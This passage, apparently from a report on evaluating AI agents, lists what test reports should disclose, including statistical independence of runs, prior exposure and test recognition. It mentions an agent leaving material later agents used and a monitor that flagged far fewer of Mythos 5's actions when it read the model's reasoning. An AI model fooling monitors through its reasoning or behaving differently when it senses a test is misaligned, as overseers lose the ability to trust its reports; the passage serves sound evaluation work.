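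- *The number of independent cases.* A rate of 29.2% could come from 7 of 24 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 13–51%, or from 70 of 240, with an interval of about 24–35%. Both intervals assume independent runs. In AISI's July exercise, one agent left material that later agents found and used, so even separate runs were not independent.
- *The effort.* The report should give the computing budget, any human help, and whether the tester adapted to the system.
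- *Earlier exposure.* Readers should know whether the developers had seen these cases, or others of the same kind, before they finished training.
- *Signs of a test.* The report should describe how the testers looked for recognition and what happened when they changed the signs.
- *The grader.* An automatic monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1% of its actions in the real incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the rest of the record, it flagged about 50%.
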